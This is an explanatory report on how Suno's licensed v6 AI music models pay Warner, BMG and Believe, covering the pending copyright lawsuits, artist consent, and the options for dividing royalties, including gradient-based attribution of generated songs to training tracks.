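# How Suno v6 pays music rights holders, and its planned fan remixes of participating artists

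## Suno, the v6 models and the companies that licensed them

Suno is a Massachusetts company whose AI models generate complete songs, including vocals and lyrics, from a user's instructions. On 9 September 2026 it launched its v6 models, which it developed in partnership with three music companies: Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Music Business Worldwide that a portion of Suno's revenue would go to its partners from that day on (*Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG*, 2026). Suno is also developing a product around individual artists, who can choose to take part and earn money when they do. Brody told Engadget that people will be able to use it to create with and remix the participating artists' music (*Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner and BMG*).

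The revenue share took effect at launch, but the artist remix product is still only planned. In *Introducing v6* (2026), Suno's co-founder and chief executive, Mikey Shulman, gave no release date, price or list of artists for it. In an interview for Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), Brody called such products "phase two" of the partnerships.

### What Suno sells

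A user types a request, such as a song that feels like midnight on a rooftop, and Suno returns two versions of a finished track. Users can also start from a voice memo, a photograph or a video. With v6, they can edit by plain instruction, such as asking to change one word of the lyrics, give the chorus to a gospel choir, or combine the vocals from one of their songs with the drums from another. Suno blocks direct requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist or an existing hit, Brody told Axios. Users can therefore already remix, but chiefly their own material, and the artist product would extend this to famous recordings.

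The v6 generation consists of three models. Suno recommends the flagship, also called v6, to people who know what they want. The second, v6-wild, gives less predictable results, and Brody pitches it to musicians who want help brainstorming. Only paying subscribers can use these two. Everyone else gets v6-mini, which is faster and more efficient.

Suno has two paid plans, Pro and Premier, and both cost less per month when billed yearly. *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, the Reuters launch story that the Utah broadcaster KSL ran, gives monthly prices of $8 and $24, which are the rates for customers who pay for a whole year at once. Customers who pay month by month owe $10 or $30, according to *All Suno Plans & Pricing*, a November 2026 page from the price-comparison site CostBench. Suno's own price page showed the same gap in April, advertising a saving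 of $24 a year on Pro and $72 on Premier for yearly billing.

| Plan | Monthly billing | Yearly billing | Models | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | v6-mini | up to 10 a day |
| Pro | $10 a month | $8 a month ($96 a year) | v6, v6-wild, v6-mini | up to 500 a month |
| Premier | $30 a month | $24 a month ($288 a year) | v6, v6-wild, v6-mini | up to 2,000 a month |

Song allowances are set in credits. Each request uses 10 credits and produces two songs, according to Suno's *v6 FAQ*, so a Pro plan's 2,500 monthly credits cover 250 requests, or 500 songs. A Pro subscriber on monthly billing who uses the whole allowance pays two cents a song. Few subscribers probably do, but the figure gives an idea of how little subscription money there is per song.

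Axios reported that Suno had more than 2 million paying subscribers and more than $300 million in annual recurring revenue as of February 2026. Annual recurring revenue is a company's current subscription income scaled up to twelve months, so Suno may have taken in much less over the preceding year. Dividing $300 million by 2 million subscribers gives $150 each per year, or $12.50 a month, about what one would expect if most of them were on the Pro plan.

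These figures date from the winter, so they leave out any growth since then. Axios was still using the February revenue figure in September, and Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, wrote of "more than 2 million paying subscribers" in a note that month, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026). Investors have been betting on growth. Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Suno raised more than $400 million in June at a valuation of $5.4 billion, up from $2.45 billion the previous November.

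Suno says more than 100 million people have ever used it. Perhaps one in fifty of them pays, and their subscriptions fund most of whatever rights holders receive.

### Two copyrights in one song

A recorded song has two copyrights, usually controlled by different rights holders.

In an invented example, Ben writes the melody and lyrics of a song and signs with a music publisher, a company that licenses compositions and collects the money they earn. Ana, a singer with a record contract, then records the song for her label. Ben and his publisher control the composition right, which is the copyright in the melody and lyrics. Ana's label will usually control the recording right, which is the copyright in that one performance. If another singer later covers the song for a different label, that label gets a separate recording right, but Ben and his publisher keep the composition right.

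A company that wants to use Ana's track therefore needs separate permission from two rights holders. Sometimes both belong to the same corporate group. Warner Music Group (2025) lists Atlantic and Warner Records among its labels, and its publishing arm, Warner Chappell Music, has a catalogue of more than a million copyrights. But Ana may well record for Atlantic while Ben's publisher is BMG, or a company that has no agreement with Suno. Warner can then license the recording but not the song. A musician who writes, records and releases her own music may hold both rights.

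### The three deals

In June 2024, Warner Music Group, Universal Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment sued Suno, alleging that it had trained its models on their recordings without permission. The Recording Industry Association of America, the labels' trade body, coordinated the case. Warner was the first to reach a deal, announcing a partnership with Suno on 25 November 2025 that settled its part of the litigation. Suno agreed to launch licensed models in 2026, withdraw its existing models when the new ones arrived, and restrict downloads. It also bought Songkick, a concert-discovery service, from Warner.

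The Warner announcement promises artists and songwriters control over whether their names, voices, likenesses and compositions appear in new AI-generated music. It does not specify which recordings Suno may use or the terms on which Warner Chappell's songs are included.

The BMG agreement is clearer on this point. Suno and BMG announced it on 12 August 2026, and it covers both recordings and publishing, according to *BMG and Suno Forge AI Music Alliance* (2026) from Bertelsmann, BMG's parent company. It promises protection and payment to artists and songwriters who choose to participate. The agreement also settles Suno's past use of BMG's recordings and compositions. Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno's BMG licensing deal* (2026) pointed out that this was payment for past use even though BMG had never sued Suno.

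Believe followed on 8 September, the day before the launch. It provides distribution and other services to independent artists and labels, and owns TuneCore, through which musicians release their own work on Spotify, Apple Music and similar services. In April 2026 Believe had blocked the distribution of music made with Suno because Suno's models at the time did not meet its standards. Shulman (2026), in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore*, credited "many candid conversations" for the reversal. Artists of both companies can now choose to join the new products, and songs that users make with the v6 models become eligible for release through Believe and TuneCore.

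The Believe deal differs from the other two because a distributor typically delivers music without owning it. Much of the music that passes through TuneCore belongs to the musicians who uploaded it, so Believe can offer them a way to take part but has no large catalogue of TuneCore songs of its own to license. Unlike BMG's announcement, Shulman's does not separate recordings from compositions.

Universal and Sony, the other two plaintiffs of 2024, have no such agreement with Suno and are still suing it.

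### What Suno trained v6 on

According to Brody, Suno trained v6 from scratch on different data from its earlier models. Reports differ on what that data contained on launch day. Axios, which interviewed Brody, reported that it combined licensed Warner music with Suno user data, and that music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists was "now being added". MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* lists BMG recordings in the original training data as well. The music distributor RouteNote lists all three partners. A New York Times report, as summarized in Business Report's *From pirate to partner?*, mentions only Warner and describes its recordings as the primary source.

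The Axios version is the most convincing. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it had begun adding BMG's music, and Schmahl (2026), writing for the music-technology site Gearnews, reported that the music would be added gradually from the day after the launch. The timing also supports this version. Suno announced the BMG deal four weeks before the release and the Believe deal one day before, which is late to supply music for a model built from scratch, though the companies may have been exchanging files before the announcements. The broader claim may come from Brody, who spoke more loosely to Music Business Worldwide of data "licensed from these partners".

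Suno can add new songs to a finished model only by training it further. None of these reports explains whether Suno is updating v6 with the BMG and Believe music or holding that music for a later version.

Even the size of the Warner portion is not public, so nobody outside the two companies can compare it with the tens of millions of songs used to train the earlier models. Brody said Warner "has basically figured out which music to hand over", which suggests that the portion is a selection from Warner's catalog rather than all of it.

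Suno told Music Business Worldwide that "user data" means signals about which songs users prefer, rather than the recordings they upload. Every request produces two versions of a song, so the company can gather signals about which one the user preferred, and it uses many such choices to work out what people enjoy. However, Suno's terms of service let it train its models on whatever users submit, without asking again, so the narrower meaning rests on Suno's word about its current practice.

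Preference data also makes v6 slightly less of a fresh start. According to Axios, Suno carried over technical and preference lessons from its earlier models. Users would have formed those preferences while listening to songs generated by models trained on unlicensed recordings. Using these lessons does not put the recordings themselves into v6, but it means v6 builds partly on the models trained on them.

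Brody was firm that the new training data "doesn't include data from Universal or Sony". Asked how v6 could be an improvement without their recordings, he said that much of what makes these models better is how Suno designs them and tunes them to people's preferences. His statement seems to concern recordings and may leave out compositions. Suppose Ana records a song for Warner that was written by Ben, whose publisher belongs to Universal. Ana's track would then include a Universal composition. Brody did not say whether Warner filtered out such tracks before handing over its music.

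### The end of the older models

Suno retired all its earlier models when it launched v6, as its settlement with Warner required. Axios describes the settlement as an agreement to shut down the original model and work with labels to build a new one on fully licensed material.

The training data behind Suno's old models is now fairly well known. A hacker who broke into Suno's systems passed on data about its training libraries, and 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* reported that the company had scraped millions of songs and lyrics from those services and others. In a court filing of 1 September 2026, Suno admitted that it had used YT-DLP, a downloading program, to obtain training audio from YouTube. It maintains that its use of copyrighted music was lawful under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.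 In a case brought by the collecting society GEMA, a Munich court found on 31 July that Suno had infringed copyright under German law, but that judgment is not final. Switching off the old models does not end these disputes, because they concern how Suno built those models.

Suno says that songs made with the old models also stay in users' libraries. Their makers can still play, share, remaster and cover them, but any new versions must come from v6. Custom models, which subscribers had tuned with their own audio, moved to v6 automatically. A subscriber can therefore use a licensed model to rework a song that an unlicensed model produced in 2025.

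## What Suno pays rights holders, and what triggers a payment

Suno's older models are gone, so every new song on the platform and nearly all of the company's subscription revenue come from v6. Suno says it shares part of that revenue with Warner, BMG and Believe, but has not disclosed how much. Warner's executives have suggested that the payments depend on how much people use Suno, which could work quite differently from a revenue share.

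### What Suno and Warner have said

Brody's most direct statement came at the launch, when he told Music Business Worldwide that "a portion of our revenue will be shared with our partners". He told Engadget that the partnership "starts generating revenue for our partners" on 9 September. That confirms the date but could describe almost any kind of payment. Axios also reported, from its own interview with him, that the agreements include revenue sharing.

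Kyncl described the same arrangement in a staff note quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*, writing that Warner's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's paying subscribers. He called this a "creation-based revenue stream" because until now they had earned money when people consumed music, and v6 lets them earn when people make it.

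In Suno's announcement, Shulman wrote of "revenue opportunities across the music ecosystem" and promised to pay artists who join the later product, but he did not say what the partners receive for v6. The public evidence for a revenue share is therefore mainly Brody's interviews and Kyncl's note, which agree with each other and come from opposite sides of the contract.

Gizmodo's *AI Song Generator Suno Releases New Model Developed With Warner Music* reports that Brody told Bloomberg Suno would pay labels and publishers for the copyright in the music it trains on. The money is therefore for a training licence, but this doesn't establish how Suno calculates the amount, which could be a flat fee, a percentage of revenue or a charge per song. The headline of Bloomberg's launch story, which the investment-research site AllMind carries as *AI Music Startup Suno Launches New Models That Pay Labels*,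 could suggest instead that labels earn money each time someone uses a v6 model.

The better evidence for payment by use comes from Warner. On an earnings call in the first half of 2026, Armin Zerza, then its chief financial officer, said the Suno deal had a "variable and accretive" structure, with compensation tied to consumption, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno's revenue opportunity, $1.65bn M&A spending power, and TikTok*. "Variable" means the amount can rise and fall, unlike a flat annual fee, and "accretive" means Warner expects the deal to add to its earnings. Kyncl also spoke of flexible, consumption-based AI deals, according to Barchart's *5 Must-Read Analyst Questions From Warner Music Group's Q4 Earnings Call*.

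### How a revenue share differs from a per-use payment

Suno can owe very different amounts for the same user under the two systems. Suppose, for illustration, that it owed rights holders either 30% of its revenue or three cents per song generated.

| Hypothetical user, one month | Pays Suno | Rights holders get, at 30% of revenue | Rights holders get, at three cents a song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro subscriber who makes 100 songs | $10 | $3 | $3 |
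| Pro subscriber who makes 200 songs | $10 | $3 | $6 |
| Pro subscriber who makes 500 songs | $10 | $3 | $15 |
| Free user who makes 300 songs | $0 | $0 | $9 |

When the subscriber goes from 100 songs to 200, the per-use payment doubles and the revenue share stays the same. At the full Pro allowance of 500 songs, per-use payments would total $15 on a $10 subscription. The free user, who makes ten songs a day with v6-mini, brings in no subscription money. A revenue share therefore gives rights holders nothing for those 300 songs a month, while per-use payments would require Suno to cover $9 from other sources.

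A low enough fee would avoid the worst of this. At half a cent a song, the most active Pro subscriber would cost Suno $2.50 a month, and the credit system already limits how many songs anyone can make. A per-use payment is therefore workable in principle, but Suno would still have to pay for songs made by free users, who by the company's figures are the great majority of people who have tried it.

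Payments under a revenue share depend indirectly on use. Someone who runs out of credits may move from Pro to Premier, and subscribers who reach their monthly download limit can buy more downloads, both of which add to Suno's revenue. But if Suno doubled everyone's song allowance without raising its prices, it would owe its partners nothing extra for the additional music under a pure revenue share.

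### Which reading fits the evidence

Suno more likely pays rights holders a share of revenue than a charge for each song. Brody spoke of a revenue share at the launch, and Kyncl said the money comes from paying subscribers, whereas a charge per song would presumably cover free users' songs too. Nobody at Suno or Warner has publicly confirmed a charge per song.

Zerza's remark could be consistent with this. A percentage of revenue is variable, and a finance chief might use "consumption" to mean customer spending on a service. Use may also affect how Suno divides the money among its partners, even if revenue determines the total. On streaming services, a label's share of subscription money depends largely on how often people play its recordings, and Warner may have wanted something similar from Suno. That would be harder to do because a song generated by v6 can't be matched to a single recording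 the way a play can.

The contract could also combine several triggers. Warner has agreements of this kind elsewhere. *YouTube paid Warner Music about $1bn in fiscal 2026* (Boles, 2026) reports that the company's growth in subscription streaming comes largely from terms that guarantee it a minimum payment per subscriber. If Suno had promised its partners 30% of its revenue, with a minimum of $2.75 a month per subscriber, a customer on monthly Pro billing would generate $3 for them, which clears the minimum. A customer who pays by the year, at $8 a month, would generate only $2.40. Suno would have to make up the other 35 cents, so rights holders would not bear the whole cost of its discount.

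Reports also differ on whether the financial terms are secret or do not yet exist. Brody declined to disclose them to Axios, which implies that they exist, and AllMind also describes them as undisclosed. Gizmodo, however, wrote that the deal's financials "are not yet determined". Taken literally, this would mean that Suno began sharing its revenue before anyone had decided how much to share. Companies sometimes set money aside and settle the details later, but Warner had signed its agreement more than nine months before the launch.

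Gizmodo's remark may refer to how labels will divide the royalties among artists and songwriters, since it comes directly after a sentence on that step. I suspect this simpler explanation would be hard to rule out.

The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* reports that labels earn from launch day, but that the planned product has no payment structure yet for artists. What Suno pays its partners is therefore better described as undisclosed than undecided.

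### How much money this could be

Suno's last public revenue figure, from February, was $300 million a year. At that revenue, its partners would receive $30 million a year if their combined share were 10%, $90 million if it were 30%, and $150 million if it were 50%. These percentages are hypothetical and don't come from Suno or its partners.

If Warner received half of the middle sum, or $45 million, Suno would supply about 0.6% of Warner's revenue, which was $7.437 billion in fiscal 2026 (the twelve months to 30 September). According to the estimates Boles gives, Spotify brought Warner about $1.56 billion that year and YouTube about $1.04 billion.

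This is hard to reconcile with what Warner has told investors. Zerza expected the partnership to deliver "material top and bottom line growth", meaning growth in both revenue and profit, starting in fiscal 2027. But $45 million is small compared with Warner's revenue growth in fiscal 2026, which was about $730 million. To supply even 1% of Warner's revenue, Suno would have to pay it about $74 million, a quarter of what Suno was earning at the February rate.

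Zerza probably assumed Suno would grow. If Suno's revenue reached $1 billion under the same hypothetical terms, Warner would receive $150 million, or about 2% of its own fiscal 2026 revenue. Kyncl's note also covers the AI products that Spotify, Udio, Klay and Stability are preparing. Together, these deals might produce material revenue for Warner even if Suno's part remained modest.

Coverage of Warner's results in November gives no figure for Suno. Boles' account of the annual filing and the call with analysts gives figures only for Spotify, YouTube and Apple. Proactive's *Warner Music revenue hits record as annual adjusted earnings rise 22%* (2026) attributes the record year to subscription streaming and cost savings. Lind (2026), in *The Biz*, quotes a statement by Kyncl that does not mention Suno either.

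v6 was unlikely to make a visible difference to Warner's results, because the company's financial year included only the first 22 days after the launch. At $45 million a year, those days would be worth about $2.7 million. Suno is also unlikely to be named in Warner's results soon. American accounting rules require a company to report any customer that supplies 10% or more of its revenue, and for Warner that threshold is about $744 million, more than twice Suno's revenue in February. The results for October to December will be the first to cover a full quarter of v6, but Warner could easily include the money in a broader category.

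### The terms that remain private

The most obvious missing detail is the percentage, but it would mean little without a definition of revenue. Brody's phrase "our revenue" could mean revenue before or after taxes and app-store fees. If Suno could first deduct $2 in costs from a $10 subscription, a 30% share would fall from $3 to $2.40. It is also unclear whether the share covers extra downloads, the Songkick business or the vinyl records that Suno plans to press for users at an estimated $45 each.

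It is also not public whether Suno promised any partner a minimum guarantee or paid an advance. A minimum guarantee is an amount the partner receives however badly the business does. An advance is money paid up front that the recipient's later earnings must first pay back. For example, if Warner had received a $50 million advance and then earned $45 million a year from v6, it would receive no further money for more than thirteen months, even though it was earning money throughout that period.

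Equity could matter even more, but Suno and its partners have not disclosed whether any deal included shares in the company. A hypothetical 1% stake would have been worth $24.5 million at Suno's November 2025 valuation and $54 million at its June valuation, ignoring any dilution from the new shares. That gain of nearly $30 million in seven months would be similar to a year of revenue-share payments in the examples above. It would come from investors' expectations and have no direct connection to how often people used a particular artist's music.

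How Suno divides the money among its partners is also unclear. This will matter if more companies sign, which Brody told Music Business Worldwide is "absolutely our goal". If Suno pays all its partners from one pool, a deal with Universal would leave less for Warner, BMG and Believe unless Suno enlarged the pool. If it has instead promised each partner a separate percentage, the existing partners would lose nothing and Suno would keep less of its revenue.

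A revenue share pays the right amount only if the payer reports its revenue accurately. Music contracts often let the recipient send accountants to check the payer's books, but the companies have not disclosed any such audit rights here. Suno is private and, unlike Warner, does not have to publish accounts, so a partner without audit rights would largely have to trust Suno's figures.

### Payment for past use

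Some of what Suno pays is unrelated to v6. Its agreement with BMG also settles its earlier use of BMG's recordings and songs, and MusicRadar's *AI's ties to major labels deepen as Suno strikes licensing deal* describes the compensation for training as both retrospective and continuing. Suno would owe the retrospective part even if it lost all its subscribers, whereas the continuing part would depend on keeping them if it is a revenue share.

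The licence and the settlement may not cover the same people. According to MusicRadar, Suno gets a licence only to the music of BMG artists who choose to participate. But the press release quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG* describes a settlement for prior use of BMG's recordings and publishing works in general, without limiting it to participants. The settlement may therefore cover recordings by artists who decline to take part in v6. The announcement does not specify whether those artists get any of the money.

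Warner's position is similar, since its agreement both ended a lawsuit over past training and began a partnership. Rolling Stone India reported that neither company disclosed financial terms for the settlement or the partnership. If Warner received a lump sum on signing in November 2025, the payment probably fell within fiscal 2026. Warner's record year could then include a fair amount of money from Suno, almost none of it earned by v6.

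In the part of its public statement quoted in Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026), Believe promises compensation to artists who consent to participate but does not mention music that Suno may already have used.

### Who is outside the payments

Several large rights holders have no licensing deal with Suno and are suing it for money. Three of them are collecting societies, which license music for songwriters and publishers and pass on the money they collect. Music Business Worldwide described where the main cases stood when v6 launched, and its *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026) adds detail on the societies.

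| Claimant | Case | Position in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony | US, filed June 2024, over training on their recordings | Continuing, with the gathering of evidence due to close on 30 September |
| GEMA, Germany | Munich Regional Court, over use of its members' music | Suno lost on 31 July, but the judgment is not final and damages are not yet set |
| Koda, Denmark | Copenhagen City Court, filed November 2025 | Continuing |
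| SOCAN, Canada | Federal Court of Canada, filed 2 September, over songs that Suno generates and streams to Canadian users | Just begun |
| Round Hill Music, a publisher | US, filed 17 August against Suno and the data-scraping firm Bright Data | Just begun, and Round Hill says it does not intend to settle |

Potential damages in the American cases far exceed any plausible revenue share. Universal and Sony began with 560 recordings and want to add 61,026 works, which could raise the maximum damages above $9 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide. That is well over Suno's $5.4 billion valuation, but it assumes the highest possible award for every work, and Suno opposes the addition. A New York judge has already refused a near-identical request by Sony in its case against Udio, Suno's closest rival. Round Hill says its damages could approach or exceed $1 billion.

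Universal and Sony amended their complaint on 25 August to allege that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. They want $2,500 for each time it did so, on top of damages for infringement. The allegation could also weaken Suno's main defence, fair use. Complete Music Update points to an earlier case against the AI company Anthropic, in which the judge held that fair use fails if the company obtained its training material illegally. Suno denies that its downloading was unlawful. It also argues that the labels cannot claim for the bypassing, presumably because the protection was YouTube's and so was any injury.

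GEMA, a collecting society that never reached a deal with Suno, has won the most so far. The Munich court awarded it damages and ordered Suno to disclose information about the revenue it has earned. Suno is considering an appeal. If the order survives, GEMA may learn more about Suno's finances than the public knows about any of the partnerships.

SOCAN's case is different because it challenges the songs Suno generates and their streaming, not the training, so replacing the old models with licensed ones would not by itself resolve it. A songwriter can also be represented on both sides of these disputes. Ben, the songwriter in the earlier example, could have BMG as his publisher and belong to GEMA, and BMG's agreement with Suno may not cover the rights GEMA manages for him.

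The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists have filed another American lawsuit over the use of their names and likenesses. Many other musicians whose work Suno may have scraped have neither a licensing deal nor a lawsuit, and nothing in the public statements suggests that Suno will pay them for v6.

### What v6 owes to the older models

Suno maintains that v6 contains no data from Universal or Sony, so it has no v6 training licence to pay them for. One objection is that v6 still profits from their music. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that the most important ingredient is "the accumulation of the team's learnings" about what users want, along with technical advances, and the team learned much of this from the older, unlicensed models. Those models also attracted all the subscribers behind the $300 million figure, so much of the revenue can be traced to them too. Universal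 and Sony get no share of what those subscribers now pay, although Warner, BMG and Believe do.

Suno has two answers to this. The first is Brody's point about design and tuning, and he adds that the new training data is a small part of what the partnerships are about. The second, made by Suno's lawyers in court, goes further. They call the original training "quintessential fair use" because the copying happened out of public view and served to create a new product that does not infringe. If they are right, Suno needed no permission for that training and owes nothing for it.

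The first answer is only partly convincing, because the more v6's quality depends on accumulated experience, the more it matters how Suno gained that experience. But copyright protects recordings and compositions, and does not generally cover an engineer's knowledge of how to build a better model or a listener's preference for one chorus over another. Universal and Sony would struggle to use this objection to claim v6 revenue. They may have more success using it to show how much Suno gained from the earlier copying, if a court finds that copying unlawful.

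Brody told Axios that it was wrong to think of the partnership as a deal about data, and that its purpose was to build new products with rights holders and artists. On that view, Suno shares revenue partly to gain access to the artists it needs for its remix product. Warner, BMG and Believe began collecting their share while that product was still in development.

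## How the money reaches artists and songwriters

Suno pays its partners for v6, and they decide what each musician earns. Brody said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) that "those rightsholders are responsible for figuring out how to distribute that capital". Warner, BMG and Believe have each promised musicians some of the money, but none has published a formula for dividing it. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) pointed out in *Suno推v6授權模型，AI做歌的收入怎麼分？* that their announcements give no individual rates, payment periods or deductions.

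### From Suno to a musician's account

Suppose Ana, the singer in the earlier example, records for a Warner label, and Ben, who wrote her song, has signed with Warner Chappell. The money for both copyrights then passes through Warner.

Someone first has to decide how much of Suno's payment goes to recordings and how much to compositions. Streaming services usually pay several times more for the recording than for the composition, but the music business has no settled custom for dividing payments for AI training. Suppose $100 of the payment is for Ana and Ben's song, Ana's royalty rate is 25%, and Ben keeps 75% of what his publisher collects. If $80 goes to the recording and $20 to the composition, Ana earns $20 and Ben $15. If each side gets $50, Ana earns $12.50 and Ben $37.50. Suno's contract with Warner may already fix this split, but neither company has disclosed it. BMG faces the same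 question because its deal also covers both rights.

Ana's label then applies her contract, which may well predate generative AI. Many recording contracts give the artist a larger share of licensing income, often half, than of sales and streams. If the label allots $10,000 to Ana's recordings, she earns $2,500 at a 25% royalty rate for sales and streams, or $5,000 if the label treats the money as licensing income and pays her 50%.

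Ana may still receive no cash. Her label keeps her royalties until they have repaid any advance, and until then her account is "unrecouped". If she still owes $40,000, a $2,500 royalty reduces her balance to $37,500, and the label keeps the whole $10,000. A label can choose to pay out royalties from certain income even to unrecouped artists, but none of the three partners has announced that it will do so with Suno's money.

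Ben's publisher, Warner Chappell, similarly keeps its contractual share, uses the rest to recover any advance it gave him, and pays him what remains. If Ben wrote half of the song and the other writer's publisher has no agreement with Suno, Warner Chappell may be able to collect only for Ben's half.

How money reaches an artist through Believe depends on whether the artist has a label. An independent label that Believe distributes would pay its own artists, under contracts Believe may never have seen. A musician who self-releases through TuneCore has no label in between and usually no advance to repay. But Believe has not announced what commission, if any, it will take. It is also unclear whether the money would cover the musician's songwriting as well as recordings.

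Lump sums from Suno, such as a settlement or an advance, are harder to divide because they may not correspond to particular songs. According to Axios, Kyncl's promise to Warner's artists and songwriters concerned revenue from Suno's subscribers, and he gave no formula for sharing it. He did not mention the settlement. Celine Joshua, who runs BMG's global marketing and streaming, told Music Business Worldwide that the company's agreement establishes "clear economics", but BMG has not said publicly how it will share the payment for past use.

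### Consent to training and consent to the artist product

An artist can be asked for two permissions. One lets Suno train a model on her music, and the other lets fans use her music, voice or name in the later artist product. In their statements, the companies often use words such as "choice" and "participate" for both, without distinguishing them.

Warner's promise to let artists choose whether to take part mainly concerns the planned fan remixes. The opt-in it announced with the partnership covers the use of an artist's identity and compositions "in new AI songs", as Kyncl put it in Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. He did not mention recordings, and using music in a new song is different from training a model on it.

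When Rolling Stone asked about training at v6's release, Suno did not disclose whether artists had individually opted in, and Brody answered that Warner had decided what to provide, according to 林's summary of the report. Warner may have asked some of its artists privately, but nothing public suggests that it asked them one by one. It may not have needed to, because a label that controls the recording right can often license a recording without the performer's approval, though some artists' contracts restrict this.

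BMG's wording is broader. Its deal covers artists and songwriters "who choose to participate", with no separate rule for training, and Joshua called choice "the guiding principle". On an ordinary reading, BMG needs people's consent before it gives Suno their music. BMG announced the deal four weeks before v6 launched, and Suno had begun adding BMG's music by the launch. Four weeks is enough time to ask a limited number of people, and BMG may have started earlier. It has not described how it asks, or whether an artist and a songwriter must both agree before Suno can use a song.

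Believe distinguishes the two permissions most clearly. Music from "participating Believe and TuneCore artists and labels" goes into the models, while artists and labels can separately opt in to later products, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* (2026). A self-releasing TuneCore artist presumably decides for herself, but an artist on an independent label could find her music in v6 because the label agreed. Believe promises payment to "artists who consent to participate", but it is unclear what happens when only the label has consented.

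| Company | Permission to train | Permission for later artist products | Who is promised money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | Warner chose the music; whether it asked artists is undisclosed | Artists and songwriters opt in | Warner's artists and songwriters |
| BMG | Artists and songwriters who choose to participate | Same wording | Those who participate |
| Believe | Participating artists and labels | Separate opt-in for artists and labels | Artists who consent |

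Kyncl's promise is the widest of the three. Taken literally, it would include a Warner singer who refuses to join the artist product, and perhaps even one whose recordings Warner never gave to Suno. In Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*, Brody said that remixes would bring "additional revenue streams for the artists who participate". "Additional" is consistent with some v6 money reaching artists before any remix money does, but he did not explain which artists.

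### Three ways to divide a pool

A label that receives one payment for thousands of tracks needs a rule for dividing it. The label could pay the same amount for every track used in training, pay artists in proportion to their streams, or use attribution to estimate how much each track contributed to the songs people generated and pay accordingly.

Suppose a label has $1,000,000 to divide for recordings. It supplied 10,000 tracks and pays its artists 25% of what their tracks earn. One artist made 20 of those tracks, which account for 1% of the 10,000 tracks' streams and 0.5% of the attributed influence.

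| Method | Artist's share of the pool | Her tracks earn | She receives at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally per training track | 20 of 10,000, or 0.2% | $2,000 | $500 |
| By streaming share | 1% | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| By attribution | 0.5% | $5,000 | $1,250 |

The highest result is five times the lowest, although Suno pays the label the same amount in each case. If the artist has a large unrecouped balance, she receives no cash for now under any of the three methods, which differ only in how quickly they reduce that balance.

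Paying equally per track is easy to check because the label only has to count tracks. But a 40-second interlude earns as much as a hit, and an artist with a large catalogue earns more regardless of how often people listen to it.

Streaming share uses figures that labels already have. In *Why This Messy Suno/WMG Deal Is Still a Big Win for Musicians*, Thurlow expected Warner to divide its Suno money this way among artists who opted in. He says the AI audio company ElevenLabs does the same in its deals with the publisher Kobalt and with Merlin, which licenses music for independent labels. He considered this method imperfect but preferable to an "ultimately unproven tech stack". His prediction is plausible, but Warner has not confirmed it.

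The method still requires a decision about whose streams to count. In the example, the artist has 1% of the streams of the tracks the label supplied. Suppose the label divided the money only among artists who had joined the later product, including her, and their tracks accounted for 40% of those streams. She would then have 2.5% of the smaller group's streams. Her payment would rise from $2,500 to $6,250, and artists who stayed out would receive nothing.

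A more basic objection to streaming share is that it rewards popularity on Spotify, which may have little to do with what a model learned. A model could learn more from a little-known album of unusual drum recordings than from another pop single. Attribution is meant to measure what each recording contributed, but it is by far the hardest of the three methods to do well.

### How attribution works

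Attribution tries to answer a hypothetical question: how would a generated song have changed if a particular track had been missing from the training data? The most direct way to find out is to train the model again without that track. For 10,000 tracks, this would mean 10,000 more rounds of training, so researchers estimate the answer. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, describe the usual procedure:

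1. Cut the training music into short segments. For each one, calculate the small changes to the model's internal numbers that would make it better at predicting that segment. This list of changes is based on what mathematicians call a gradient.
2. Calculate the same kind of list for the generated song.
3. Compare the two lists. The simplest method multiplies each number in one by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. A high score means that learning from the segment also pushes the model towards producing the generated song.
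4. Repeat this for every segment, so that each has a score for that song.

A royalty system would then have to convert the scores into shares of money. Negative scores complicate this, because they mean the track is estimated to have made the generated song less likely.

To test the scores, researchers remove the highest-ranked segments and retrain the model. They also retrain it with the same number of segments removed at random, then compare the two models. If the scores are valid, the first model should be less likely to produce the song in question.

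Han and colleagues ran this test on two open music models, MusicGen and InspireMusic, in two sizes each. They trained the models further on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks, generated 480 pieces of music, and then removed 3,000 segments at a time. Removing high-scoring segments had more effect on average than removing random ones in all four models, for both attribution methods they tested this way, so the scores do contain information about influence.

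### Why the results are uncertain

The same experiment also exposed a problem for anyone who wants to pay royalties from these scores. Some segments score highly for almost everything a model produces. Han and colleagues therefore divide each score into three parts:

*score = average for all generated music + extra for a group of similar outputs + remainder for this one output*

For example, if a segment scores 3.0 for one generated song, 1.2 of that might be its average across all songs and 0.8 might be common to a group of songs that draw on the training data in similar ways, leaving 1.0 particular to that song. These groups had little to do with genre.

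Across nine attribution methods and variants, the part of the scores common to all outputs accounted for between 1.4% and 65% of their variation, compared with about 0.2% expected by chance. At the upper end, a label that paid by raw score would send much of its money to the same tracks whatever users generated. Those payments would poorly reflect what went into a particular song, though they may be defensible as general payment for training.

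The part that belongs to one song is also unstable, because it depends on how researchers group the outputs. When they grouped by patterns in the scores instead of by genre, about half of the top 50 segments changed for three of the methods, and between 20% and 36% changed for the other six. A label using such a system would have to choose a grouping, and its choice could move money from one artist to another.

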